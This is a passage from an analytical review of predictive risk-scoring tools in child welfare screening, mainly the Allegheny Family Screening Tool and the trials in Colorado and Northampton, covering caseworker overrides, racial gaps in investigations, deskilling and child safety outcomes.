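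*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, a later two-year ethnography by two of the same researchers, adds the idea of "repair work," the extra labor caseworkers do, under the usual deadlines, to restore decisions and procedures that an algorithm has disrupted. In this view, altering a CANS score is partly an attempt to fix a badly designed payment rule. The study also describes a simple tool at the agency, built around childhood trauma, that led to better outcomes but required a large investment to use properly.

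### Who is watching the overrides?

In Allegheny, a worker who disagrees with a high score usually has to do so openly. In 2018, Eubanks and the county argued about how free workers were to disagree with a score. Eubanks wrote in a book excerpt in *Wired* that a high enough score "automatically triggers an investigation." The county called that statement false in a reply published on January 31, 2018, and describes her piece as having "numerous inaccuracies."

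In her answer two weeks later, Eubanks argued that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. The county's own description of the tool supports her wording. It says that allegations "must be investigated" when the score reaches the mandatory threshold, and that the score does not replace clinical judgment "in all other circumstances." In practice, though, supervisors often stopped the process. The county said in its reply that staff screened out 30 percent of the highest-risk cases.

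Eubanks took the 30 percent as a sign that the tool had an unacceptably high error rate. That doesn't follow, because a supervisor who closes a high-scoring referral may be the one making the mistake. She was also concerned that screeners and supervisors would have "less discretion to override the tool's recommendations," as Dan Hurley had reported in the *New York Times Magazine*. Supervisors kept the power to override the high-risk protocol when the county introduced it that November. County officials later told the Associated Press, in the Pulitzer Center article, that social workers can always override the tool.

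Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they were uneasy about overriding the score. They did not know whether the analysts who reviewed overrides each month had an acceptable number in mind, but felt that in some months they had made too many. One supervisor believed that "someone's watching" to make sure most high-risk referrals went to an investigator.

The tool's designers wanted the written reason for an override to make staff slow down and reflect, but staff found it tedious. They could also use it to report scores that looked wrong, but some of the replies only explained why the score was right, and several workers gave up. They said they now had fewer critical discussions about the tool with colleagues and were less likely to disagree with it. If they remember accurately, workers in Allegheny came to defer to the score more without trusting it much.

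There was also some pressure against investigating. Investigators sometimes complained to a supervisor about having to visit families whose referrals seemed minor. The researchers watched this supervisor close a referral with a score of 13, partly to avoid burdening the investigators. One screener guessed that following the AFST every time would require at least 50 percent more caseworkers.

None of these studies traces what happened to a worker when a child was hurt after an override, so the effect of blame is largely inferred. A supervisor who closes a high-risk referral leaves a written reason on file. If the child is then injured, anyone reviewing the case will see the high score and who overrode it. A supervisor who follows the score and sends an investigator to a safe family leaves no such record of a mistake. The fear that workers described was the more mundane one of being accused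 of not using the tool.

If an agency counts only overrides, staff learn that agreeing with the score is safe. The agency could reduce this imbalance by also reviewing a sample of cases in which staff followed a high score and asking for their reasons.

### When the score fades into the background

Allegheny's workers say they disagree with the tool less than they used to, but in the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the score's influence faded. Allegheny's approval rule may explain some of the difference, because workers find a default harder to ignore than a score.

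Workers may change how they use a score without losing interest in it, so an agency can't tell whether they still use it just by checking how often they agree with it. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which workers with access to an algorithm did not investigate high-scoring children more often than workers without it. But they did shift their investigations toward children who were at higher risk of harm in ways the score did not capture.

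### Do workers lose skill?

Critics worry about deskilling, where workers who rely on a score become worse at judging families without it. The best test so far comes from the AFST's software fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues had suggested that screeners coped with the wrong scores partly because many had learned the job before the tool existed. If so, junior screeners should have coped worse.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that junior screeners, who had never done the job without a score, adjusted for errors in the score by about as much as senior screeners did. Among referrals without the mandatory label, screeners were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when the same score was correct. The increase was about 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior screeners and 14 for temporary staff. Junior screeners still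 investigated fewer of these families than senior screeners did.

This is good evidence against a rapid loss of skill, but it can't rule out a slow one, because the data on the fault end in July 2018, two years after the tool's launch. Junior screeners also worked close to senior ones in an open office where people discussed puzzling scores, so they may have picked up skills that later screeners would have nobody to learn from. The fault mainly tested whether screeners checked the records, so it couldn't show whether they had become worse at questioning callers.

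A direct test of long-term deskilling in child welfare screening would withhold the score at random and compare workers who had trained with it to those who had trained without it. Cheng and Chouldechova propose a simpler first step, counting each screener's years of experience with the AFST separately from their years without it. Until someone does either, long-term deskilling remains a reasonable conjecture.

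Caseworkers' complaints about CANS are about losing discretion rather than skill, though they are sometimes taken as evidence of deskilling. Most of those interviewed by Saxena and colleagues felt that the tool had reduced them to collecting data for a formula, but their workarounds suggest that they still had their own views about what each child needed. By contrast, 17 of the 20 believed that 7ei helped develop their expertise. The study did not test whether it had, but the belief is plausible because 7ei requires a team to talk through what is happening to a child and why, and a new caseworker can learn from that discussion in a way they can't from a number alone.

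## Do screeners' overrides narrow racial gaps, or does the score?

Screeners' overrides narrowed the gap between how often the county investigated Black and White children. The gap would have been about twice as large if the county had followed the AFST automatically. It also appears to have shrunk after the county introduced the AFST, though by less, and it is harder to say whether the score was the reason. The first finding comes from university researchers who did not build the tool, while the strongest evidence for the second comes from a paper by three researchers, two of whom helped build it.

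### Screeners compared with the score alone

Cheng and colleagues studied children referred between August 2016 and May 2018, leaving out referrals in which staff had no choice. They worked out what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and closed the rest. They chose 15 because the screen labeled scores of 15 to 20 as high risk and this cutoff would have led to about as many investigations as screeners actually ordered. They used the corrected scores, not the faulty ones that screeners saw until December 2017.

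Under this automatic policy, the county would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of White children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Screeners actually sent 62 percent of Black children and 53 percent of White children for investigation, a gap of 9 points. The cutoff of 15 produces one of the larger gaps, but the automatic policy's gap was larger than the screeners' at every cutoff from 10 to 20.

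Screeners were somewhat more likely to investigate Black children than White children at both high and low scores, so they did not narrow the racial gap by giving Black families the benefit of the doubt more often. The paper's counts imply that among children with high scores, screeners closed the referrals of 31 percent of Black children and 35 percent of White children. Among children with scores below 15, they investigated 45 percent of Black children and 40 percent of White children.

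The overall gap shrank anyway because screeners overrode the score so often. Closing high-scoring referrals spared more Black children an investigation, since more of them had high scores, and investigating low-scoring referrals added more White children, since more of them had low scores. If screeners had overridden the score at the same overall rates but equally across races, the gap would have been about 5 points instead of 9. Some of the racial difference in overrides may be justified, because the score groups are broad enough to put a child who scored 20 with one who scored 15.

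In July 2021, the researchers showed the results to nine screeners and four supervisors and asked them to explain the smaller gap. Four screeners and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on a family's race, and one supervisor said, "I have no idea what races people are." Another supervisor thought that looking at the whole case had reduced the gap, but that this was "not the intention, just the outcome." The researchers observed one such decision after a judge asked the agency to look into the family of a child in custody. The score was 20, but the screener wanted to close the referral because investigating the home would serve no purpose while the child was locked up.

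Five screeners said they did consider race, to allow for bias in who gets reported. One was reviewing a referral about a 15-year-old boy who had not been to the dentist in five years and needed nine root canals. The screener said the dentist had known this and had not reported him "because he's white." These accounts are plausible, but the screeners gave them at least three years after the decisions, and anti-discrimination law gives staff a reason to say they ignore race.

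### The county's objections and the second analysis

Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, told the Associated Press that the automatic policy was a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how staff used the tool, according to the Pulitzer Center article. Rittenhouse and colleagues also call the simulation purely theoretical, and the county never let the score decide. But the simulation shows what the county could expect if it pressed staff to follow the score more closely.

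The county also objected that the researchers had used old data, and on April 27, 2022, it sent them a new dataset that identified individual children more reliably and marked which families already had an open case. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the study in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The number of records for the period after the launch fell from 51,750 to 35,697, but the main result held. Under the automatic policy, which relied on the score alone, the county would have investigated 68 percent of Black children and 50 percent of White children, a gap of 18 percentage points. Screeners investigated 50 percent of Black children and 43 percent of White children, a gap of 7 points.

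In the first analysis, screeners investigated about 10 percentage points more children after the launch than before it, but in the second there was no noticeable change. The new data also weaken one reason for the cutoff of 15, because the automatic policy would now have investigated 58 percent of children, while screeners investigated about 47 percent. A higher cutoff would make the comparison fairer. However, the Pulitzer Center article describes another study that assumed a comparable number of investigations, in which the score alone would have selected two-thirds of Black children and about half of all other children.

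### Screening before and after the AFST

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after August 2016, using 79,725 GPS referrals, which mostly allege neglect. They counted a referral as Black if it involved at least one Black child, and as White if it involved at least one White child and no Black children. They then estimated this equation:

*y* = β₀·Black + β₁·Post + β₂·(Black × Post) + β₃·*X* + month and year effects + error

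*y* is 1 if screeners investigated the referral and 0 if they closed it. "Black" is 1 for a Black referral, and "Post" is 1 for a referral made after the launch. *X* stands for other facts about the referral, such as the allegation, who reported it and the children's ages. The coefficient β₀ is the racial gap before the launch, β₁ is the change in the rate for White referrals, and β₂ is the change for Black referrals minus the change for White ones. A negative β₂ means that the gap shrank.

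In the simplest version, without *X* or the month and year effects, β₀ is 10.9 percentage points, β₁ is −0.7 and β₂ is −3.3. The investigation rate fell by 0.7 points for White referrals and by 4.0 points for Black referrals, so the gap narrowed from 10.9 to 7.6 points. Among referrals with the same score and similar characteristics, the gap fell from 6.4 to 3.3 points. The rest of the gap, which is associated with differences in scores and characteristics, hardly changed (from about 4.5 to 4.3 points), so nearly all of the narrowing seems to have come from screeners treating similar referrals more alike.

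This method assumes that, without the AFST, investigation rates for Black and White referrals would have risen or fallen by the same amount (the parallel-trends assumption). Any change in the gap can then be attributed to the tool. Researchers can't test this assumption directly, but they can check whether the two rates moved together before the tool launched. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated the gap for each quarter and saw no consistent trend before the launch. However, the estimates were noisy, and the gap was already unusually small in the last quarter before the launch.

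Other changes made at the same time could also violate the assumption. Rittenhouse and colleagues knew of none connected with the launch. But the county's evaluators list several, including a new rule that required a preliminary home visit for families with four or more referrals in two years and no formal investigation. If more Black than White families met that condition, the rule could have changed the racial gap even if the score had no effect.

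The gap narrowed most among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, falling 6.0 points from a starting level of 9.2. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute this mainly to the rule that makes investigation the default for the highest scores. The narrowing among high-scoring referrals lasted, but the overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then widened again, though not all the way back.

### Fewer differences in removals

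Before the AFST, Black referrals were 3.7 percentage points more likely than White referrals to be followed by a foster care placement within three months. In the same before-and-after comparison, this gap fell by 1.9 points. Investigators don't see the score, so it can affect removals only by changing which families they visit.

For removals, the researchers could also use CPS referrals as a control group. The county must investigate all of these referrals, so the AFST could not affect which of those families it visited. The researchers calculated how much the removal gap had changed among GPS referrals and subtracted the change among CPS referrals. This cancels out anything that changed the gap equally in both groups, such as a general effort by investigators to avoid removing Black children. The estimated reduction was 1.7 points, about half of the original gap, but it was statistically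 significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan have a stake in the result. They disclose that the county hired them to build the AFST, that they still work with the county on other projects, and that they have interests in a data consulting company. Rittenhouse discloses no such ties. The findings may still be right, and other researchers can ask the county for the data.

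The estimates have also changed considerably. In 2022, the county gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis by the developers that found "no statistically significant effect" on the screening gap. A 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues reported smaller gaps in screening, case openings and removals. According to a county summary, the draft put the reduction in the removal gap at 73 percent, compared with 48 percent in the published paper. Changes this large make the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

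### What the county's evaluators found

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), the first evaluation the county commissioned, compared about 31,000 children referred before the AFST launched with about 34,000 referred afterward. A summary by one of Cheng's co-authors gives the racial gap in investigations in that evaluation as 9 points before the launch and 7 points after.

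But the trends that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also examined make the AFST look less helpful. Before the launch, investigation rates were falling for both groups, and faster for Black children. The AFST and the policies that came with it largely stopped the decline, most noticeably for Black children. The evaluators warn that rates might have fallen further without the tool. If so, the gap might also have narrowed more.

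The faster decline among Black children is also a problem for the parallel-trends assumption. The two studies may both be right about their own periods, since the evaluators' trend covers the 19 months before the launch, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues had data back to 2010. A short trend may be a temporary fluctuation, and investigation rates can't keep falling forever. But if the recent trend was real, the before-and-after comparison overstates the AFST's effect.

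Allegheny County stressed the more favorable results in its press release, *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), which listed a reduction in racial disparities among the main findings. The county based this claim on the rates at which investigators opened cases for Black and White children. The evaluation suggests the gap narrowed because investigators opened more cases for White children, not fewer for Black children. After the tool launched, investigations of children of both races more often led to further action or a quick new referral, but the increase lasted longer for White children and faded for Black children.

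That is an improvement only if the extra cases helped the White children. In the corrected data, screeners investigated 50.5 percent of Black children before the launch and 50.2 percent after it, which supports Logan Stapleton's statement to the Associated Press that the tool was "not decreasing the impact among Black families." Kath Xu, an attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union, questioned spending over a million dollars on a tool only for "racial disparities to stay essentially level."

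The second evaluation covered October 2019 to March 2021, under the newer model and protocols. In its 2023 summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (Phase 2)*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the racial gap shrank by 32 percent for investigations, 92 percent for case openings and 100 percent for removals within six months. Only the case-opening result was statistically significant. The summary is therefore fair in saying there was "suggestive evidence" that the removal gap was eliminated, but the 100 percent figure looks more conclusive than it is.

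The case-opening gap shrank by only 15 percent among CPS referrals, which suggests that something specific to GPS referrals caused most of the 92 percent reduction. The AFST is one possible cause, but the pandemic and the new policy on open cases might also have affected the two kinds of referral differently. The explanation from 2019 no longer fits well, because investigators were now opening cases for a smaller share of children overall. The gap probably closed because the rate for Black children fell.

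The county also notes that its evaluation agrees with Rittenhouse and colleagues and with *Better Together?*, a randomized trial in Colorado that found smaller racial gaps when screeners could see a score. The agreement between the two Allegheny studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both compare the same county before and after the same set of changes.

### How the results can all be true

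A hypothetical example shows why researchers can reach such different conclusions about the same screeners. Suppose a county receives referrals about 100 Black children and 100 White children, and 60 of the Black children and 40 of the White children have high scores.

| Screening policy | Black children investigated (high + low scores) | White children investigated (high + low scores) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
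| Screeners before the score | 40 + 15 = 55 | 22 + 21 = 43 | 12 |
| Screeners with the score | 42 + 10 = 52 | 28 + 15 = 43 | 9 |
| Score followed automatically | 60 + 0 = 60 | 40 + 0 = 40 | 20 |
| No score, earlier trend continues | 34 + 14 = 48 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 8 |

Screeners' overrides cut the racial gap to 9, from the 20 that would have resulted from following the score automatically. The gap was 12 before screeners had the score. If investigations would have kept declining without the score, the gap could have fallen to 8, in which case the score left it slightly wider.

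The example also shows how screeners' decisions could become less unequal even though the tool's recommendations were more unequal than their earlier decisions. Before they had the score, screeners investigated 67 percent of high-scoring Black children and 55 percent of high-scoring White children. With the score, they investigate 70 percent of both. The gap narrows because they now treat children with the same score alike, but they don't follow the score closely enough to reproduce its gap of 20.

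Now suppose investigators open a case for half of the high-scoring children they visit and none of the others. Before the score, they open 20 cases for Black children and 11 for White children. With the score, they open 21 and 14. The gap in case openings falls from 9 to 7, even though investigators open more cases for both groups.

### Do different screeners now decide more alike?

A score could also narrow the overall gap by changing the decisions of a few screeners whose gaps were unusually large. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the gap for each of 29 screeners who handled at least 20 referrals both before and after the launch. The gaps varied much less from screener to screener afterward, which the researchers take as a sign that the AFST made screeners more consistent.

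Part of that variation may be chance. If a screener has handled only ten Black and ten White referrals, chance could easily move the gap by 20 points. If many of the 29 screeners handled fewer referrals before the launch than after it, their gaps would vary more before it even if nobody's behavior had changed.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince set a stricter requirement in their 2019 evaluation, examining 11 screeners with at least 350 referrals in each period, and found no clear improvement. After adjusting for differences in the screeners' cases, they found that the AFST did not significantly change the variation among screeners in investigation rates or measured accuracy, overall or by race. They caution that 11 screeners were probably too few to detect a change, particularly within racial groups. Their sample also left out newer and occasional staff, who might benefit most from a common score.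 The AFST may have made screeners more consistent, but neither study is strong evidence that it did.

### Why a smaller gap may not mean less error or bias

An agency could eliminate the gap by investigating every referral or by choosing referrals at random, but either policy would be bad for both Black and White families. Equal investigation rates could also be harmful if children in one group were more often in danger, because the agency would miss more of the children in that group. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they did not establish how much of the gap that screeners removed was unwarranted.

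Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to measure the unwarranted part of the racial gap by comparing children with the same potential for future maltreatment, defined as whether a child would enter foster care within six months if left at home. No one can observe that for children whose families the agency investigated, so the researchers calculated a range. The unwarranted gap fell from 8.8–10.4 percentage points to 6.2–7.2. If this measure is sound, screeners became less biased but were still much more likely to investigate a Black child than a White child in similar danger.

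The researchers also counted two kinds of error. A missed case was a referral that screeners closed and that was followed by a removal within six months. An unnecessary investigation was one with no removal within six months. As a share of all GPS referrals, the figures were:

| Error and period | Black referrals | White referrals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed case, before AFST | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
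| Missed case, after AFST | 2.7% | 1.2% | 1.5 points |
| Unnecessary investigation, before AFST | 42.8% | 37.0% | 5.8 points |
| Unnecessary investigation, after AFST | 41.2% | 35.6% | 5.6 points |

Both errors became less common for both races, and Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the AFST reduced disparities while making Black and White children better off. But the racial gaps in these errors barely changed, even though the gap in investigations narrowed. In Black referrals, screeners were still more than twice as likely to miss a case as in White ones, and still more likely to order an investigation that led to no removal.

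These figures also use removal as a proxy for danger. If investigators or judges are quicker to remove Black children, some of the "missed" Black children were in no more danger than White children who stayed at home. And an investigation that leads to no removal may still have helped a family get services.

Measures of overall accuracy are no more reliable. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and closing a referral as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the automatic policy was right for 51.0 percent of children and screeners for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, screeners were right for 50.4 percent and the automatic policy for 48.4 percent, and the researchers no longer think they can tell which was more accurate.

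The order could change because the accuracy measure favors whoever investigates less. In the original data, roughly three-quarters of children had neither outcome, so closing every referral would have been more accurate than either the score or the screeners. The corrected data lowered the screeners' investigation rate by much more than the automatic policy's, which would by itself make the screeners look more accurate.

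Screening also affects only part of the racial gap in child protection. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite Michigan research by Baron and colleagues, who found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of that difference. Even a perfectly fair screener in Pittsburgh would receive referrals from people who may be quicker to report a Black family.

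### When judges' overrides widened the gap

Overrides don't always narrow racial gaps. Cheng and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Alex Albright of bail hearings in Kentucky, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant without money bail. Judges departed from the recommendations in ways that left Black defendants more likely than White defendants to face money bail. The racial gap was larger than it would have been if judges had followed the recommendations, and larger than before they had the algorithm.

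Suppose an algorithm recommends release without bail for 60 of 100 Black defendants and 65 of 100 White defendants. If judges reject that recommendation for 20 of the Black defendants and 10 of the White defendants, they release 40 and 55, and the gap grows from 5 to 15. Suppose also that judges released 35 Black and 45 White defendants before they had the algorithm, a gap of 10. They now release more defendants of both races, but the gap has still widened because releases rose by 10 for White defendants and only 5 for Black defendants.

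In Allegheny, the score's racial gap was so large that even overrides made without regard to race would have narrowed it. In Kentucky, the recommendations were less unequal than the decisions judges made with them, so overrides had less of a gap to narrow and more room to widen it. The contrast between screeners and judges is therefore smaller than it first appears. Allegheny's screeners were also somewhat harder on Black families when the recommendation was the same, since they closed a smaller share of Black families' high-scoring referrals and investigated a larger share of their lower-scoring ones.

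An agency that looks only at its overall racial gap could miss this pattern. It would learn more by comparing how often staff override each score for Black and White families, then reading a sample of those cases to see whether the facts explain the difference.

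## Are children safer when caseworkers see a score?

The best evidence that a score can make children safer comes from a randomized trial in Colorado. Children there had about a fifth fewer hospital visits for injuries when the teams screening their referrals could see a score. A newer trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, also had encouraging results. Three other studies found small, mixed or unclear effects. The evidence on the AFST comes from before-and-after comparisons rather than trials.

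Hospital records are a better test of safety than an agency's own records, because doctors and nurses produce them without knowing the score.

### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, followed 4,681 children referred to one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. Software randomly decided whether staff could see a household's score, and a family kept its assignment if it was reported again. Vaithianathan's Centre for Social Data Analytics built the scoring tool and ran the random assignment. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, but their trial was part of a research program led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein.

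Teams of about six people met on weekday mornings to screen referrals. After someone read the caller's account aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. It showed a score for each child, or no score if the household was in the control group. Like the AFST, the model predicted removal, but it did not use the current allegation. Staff could ignore the tool, and scores did not trigger a default decision. Staff wrote down the score in 73 percent of the cases where one was available, so they looked at it at least that often.

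The researchers counted hospital visits anywhere in the state, starting 30 days after the referral because an investigation can itself lead to medical care. There were 166 injury visits per 1,000 children without the score and about 132 with it, a fall of 21 percent. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent.

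Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of visit into a "harm index": urgent visits, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, substance exposure, diagnosed maltreatment, and assault or self-harm. All six became less common when teams could see the score, though none of the individual changes was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was significant (p = 0.046). For comparison, children removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

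It seems unlikely that families simply avoided hospitals. About the same number of children in each group visited a hospital for any reason, and less urgent visits did not fall.

### How firm is the result?

Grimon and Mills registered the six outcomes before analyzing the data, but not how they would combine them. Other ways of combining them give similar but sometimes weaker results. A count of separate visits fell by 13 percent (p = 0.10), and an index based only on whether a child had each kind of visit showed no significant change.

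Much of the effect seems to come from a few children with many hospital visits. About 1.5 percent of children in the control group were in the worst 1 percent of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6 percent of those whose teams could see a score, a difference of roughly 20 children. If those children averaged about 6 standard deviations above the mean, they would account for the entire fall in the index. Agencies most want a score to help prevent severe harm, but a result that depends on so few children could change considerably in another trial. The researchers' estimate of $1.25 million in public savings depends on the same group, since it assumes 20 fewer maltreated children at $62,500 each.

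The random assignment also went wrong twice. A coding error overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers left out. The attempted repair assigned siblings with no listed mother separately, and showed the score for all of them if any one was assigned to have it shown. A group of three such siblings therefore had a one in eight chance of being in the control group instead of one in two. The researchers adjusted for the number of siblings, which should correct this. The repair also moved 80 children from the control group to the group with scores. Under the most pessimistic assumption about those children, the fall in the index shrank to 0.041 and was no longer significant (p = 0.10).

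The estimates have changed between versions of the paper. An abstract dated January 2025 gives a 29 percent fall in injuries, but the main results table and conclusion give 21 percent. The larger figure may come from children referred in the first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer. In an earlier draft, the researchers found that teams investigated slightly fewer high-scoring children when they could see the score. That result disappeared when the researchers dropped 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool.

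The findings on race are much less certain. Only 170 of the children (3.6 percent) were Black. Among children with below-median scores, teams that did not see the scores were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while the gap was about 2 points for teams that did. But one of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 Black children, and the preregistered analysis, which used the full range of scores, found no significant reduction in the gap. Earlier versions of the paper reported strong evidence that gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income had narrowed. The researchers traced that result to a software error, and the corrected estimates are too imprecise to show any narrowing.

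### The same number of investigations, but different families

In Colorado, teams investigated about 30 percent of children whether or not they saw the score, and high-scoring children were no more likely than others to be investigated. The score therefore did not direct investigators to the highest-scoring families, which is the most obvious way it could protect children.

Teams with the score seem to have become better at recognizing danger that it did not measure. Investigators found an earlier injury in about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had the score, up from 6 percent when teams did not. Children whose referrals were closed also suffered less harm later when teams had the score. Among children scoring 16 to 20, teams without the score tended to investigate those with less recent harm in their hospital records. This tendency disappeared when teams had the score,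 although they could not see those records.

The teams' notes contain clues to how this happened. With a score available, teams mentioned siblings or custody in 63 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent without one, and more often used words that place an event in time, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarized the family's history and left the team more time to think about the call. Almost all of the fall in harm was among complicated referrals, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. However, the researchers can't rule out that seeing any number, high or low, would have drawn some attention to a family's history.

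They also distinguish between a child's risk and the benefit of investigating. Suppose that a team has time to investigate only one of two families. The first is the hungry seven-year-old's, which has a long record and a caseworker who already visits. In the second, a four-year-old has no record, but the caller describes a new partner who hits the child. In this invented example, the team would protect more children by choosing the family with the lower score and the lower risk:

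| Child | Score | Chance of serious injury if the referral is closed | Chance if investigated | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-year-old | 19 | 12% | 11% | 1 point |
| Four-year-old | 6 | 8% | 3% | 5 points |

The example is realistic in one respect. In the Colorado county, 30 percent of the children with the highest score had had an investigation in the previous year, and many had an open case. The agency might have learned little about them from another visit.

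The trial gives less direct evidence about benefit than about risk. Hospital visits and injuries show which children were in danger, but not which of them an investigation would help. The argument that teams chose investigations with greater benefits rests mainly on the overall fall in harm, and it requires the investigations to have been very effective. The paper's averages imply that children investigated when teams could see the score later suffered slightly less harm than those investigated without it, although they had apparently started out in more danger. The visits and any services that followed would therefore have had to prevent all the extra harm expected from that greater danger. That is possible, but the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate.

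### What if the score had decided?

Since the score predicted harm and teams did not follow it, an agency might wonder whether it should make them. Grimon and Mills could not test this because state law requires some investigations of low-scoring children and forbids some of high-scoring ones. They simulated it instead, using the children whose teams had no score. They ranked those children by score and supposed that the agency investigated the top 30 percent, the same share as the teams had. Each child then fell into one of four groups:

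| | Score would investigate | Score would close |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume that closing the referral would have done no harm |
| **Team closed** | Subtract an assumed benefit of investigating | Use the child's actual outcome |

The top right assumption favors the score. If a team investigated a child with a score of 4 and found a broken arm, the researchers assumed that the child would have been just as safe without the visit. For the bottom left group, they tried a range of benefits. They applied the same benefit to every child but never reduced harm below the level for a child with no relevant hospital visits.

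Even with this advantage, the score alone did no better than teams that could see it, unless investigations had implausibly large benefits. The teams' results looked somewhat better, but the difference was within the margin of error. The simulation therefore gives little reason to automate screening, but it doesn't prove that teams with a score do better than the score alone. It also can't show whether the score alone would do better than teams without a score, because its assumptions guarantee that result.

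A milder policy would leave most decisions to the team but require an investigation above a threshold. Grimon and Mills looked at children with a score of 20 whose referrals teams had closed. When teams could not see the score, these children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a mandatory rule might have protected some of them. When teams could see it, the children's later harm was only about 0.1 above average. These teams were apparently already finding most of the high-scoring children who were in danger, so a mandatory rule would mainly have added investigations of high-scoring children who were not.

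This conclusion depends on a small group, and the difference between 0.6 and 0.1 was marginally significant (p = 0.07). The simulated rule is also stricter than Allegheny's high-risk protocol, which supervisors can override. An override is most useful when a supervisor knows that a high-scoring child would gain little from a visit, and under a mandatory rule the supervisor couldn't act on that knowledge.

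### More removals in Northampton

Northampton County shows supervisors the score later, during investigations. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors received the score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for lower-risk children. It also reduced later maltreatment referrals, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

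In Northampton, the score led to more intervention for the highest-scoring children, whereas Colorado's teams investigated no more of these children than before. This difference makes sense because staff saw the score at different stages. A screening team has only a phone call and a family's records, and the law may not allow an investigation. A supervisor in Northampton already has an open investigation and can use a high score as a reason to look more closely or arrange services.

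Fewer later referrals are a good sign, but weaker evidence of safety than fewer injuries. Teachers and neighbors have less reason to report parents whose child is in foster care, so some of the drop may result directly from the extra removals. If the services caused most of the drop, the case for the score would be stronger, because families would have become safer without losing their children.

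Colorado's results also show how poorly referrals can track injuries. When teams there had the score, later referrals fell by only about 5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Referrals from the police fell by 12.5 percent and those from educators rose by 7.6 percent, though either change could be due to chance. Because the trial was small, it had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15 percent change in removals, and could have missed an increase like Northampton's.

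The extra placements also raise the problem that led Allegheny to hide its score from investigators. If seeing a high score makes investigators more likely to remove a child, the score helps cause the removal it predicts. An agency that shows scores at this stage shouldn't use the resulting removals to evaluate the model or train the next one without accounting for this effect.

### Weaker effects elsewhere

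Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated a similar tool in the Douglas County trial, where recorded meetings showed that teams rarely changed their minds after seeing a score. The trial assigned access to the score by team and day, not by family, so a family reported again could move from one group to the other. If half the meetings have access, a family with three referrals has a seven in eight chance that a team sees its score at least once. This makes it harder to compare what happens to families over time. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, which had too little statistical power to detect a modest effect, so its lack of clear results is weak evidence that the score had no effect.

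Haim and Vaithianathan had far more data from the western county where staff could see scores only in morning meetings. They compared how decisions changed in the morning and afternoon sessions after the tool was introduced, so a constant difference between morning and afternoon referrals would not by itself distort the result. Teams with scores closed slightly more low-risk referrals and assigned more of the remaining cases to a less intrusive kind of assessment. These effects weakened after the early months.

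Closing a low-risk family's referral or using a gentler assessment may benefit the family, but these are changes in what the agency did, so they can't show whether children were safer. A small change in decisions also doesn't rule out a change in safety, since teams in the Colorado trial investigated the same share of children but chose them differently. The fading is still a reason for caution about the Colorado result. Grimon and Mills found similar reductions in harm through the first three quarters of their sample and none in the last. They had little time to follow the last group, so they couldn't tell whether the effect had faded or the injuries hadn't happened yet.

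*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) is the broadest study, covering more than a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states. It examined tools that agencies used during investigations, not at the hotline. Eiermann matched children investigated after their county adopted a tool with children investigated before, from the same county and with the same race, sex, type of allegation and history of confirmed maltreatment. Investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1 percent less often after adoption. Confirmations fell for Black and Hispanic children and rose for high-risk children, many of them from families on public assistance.

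The tools did not reduce the share of children with another confirmed case within 12 months, though they were partly meant to prevent repeated maltreatment. This result may not apply to models like Colorado's, because the most widely used tool in the study was Eckerd's Rapid Safety Feedback, which Illinois, one of the eight states, abandoned. Confirmations also depend on investigators' decisions. If a high score prompts a more thorough review, staff may confirm maltreatment they would once have missed, so children could be safer even if the share doesn't fall.

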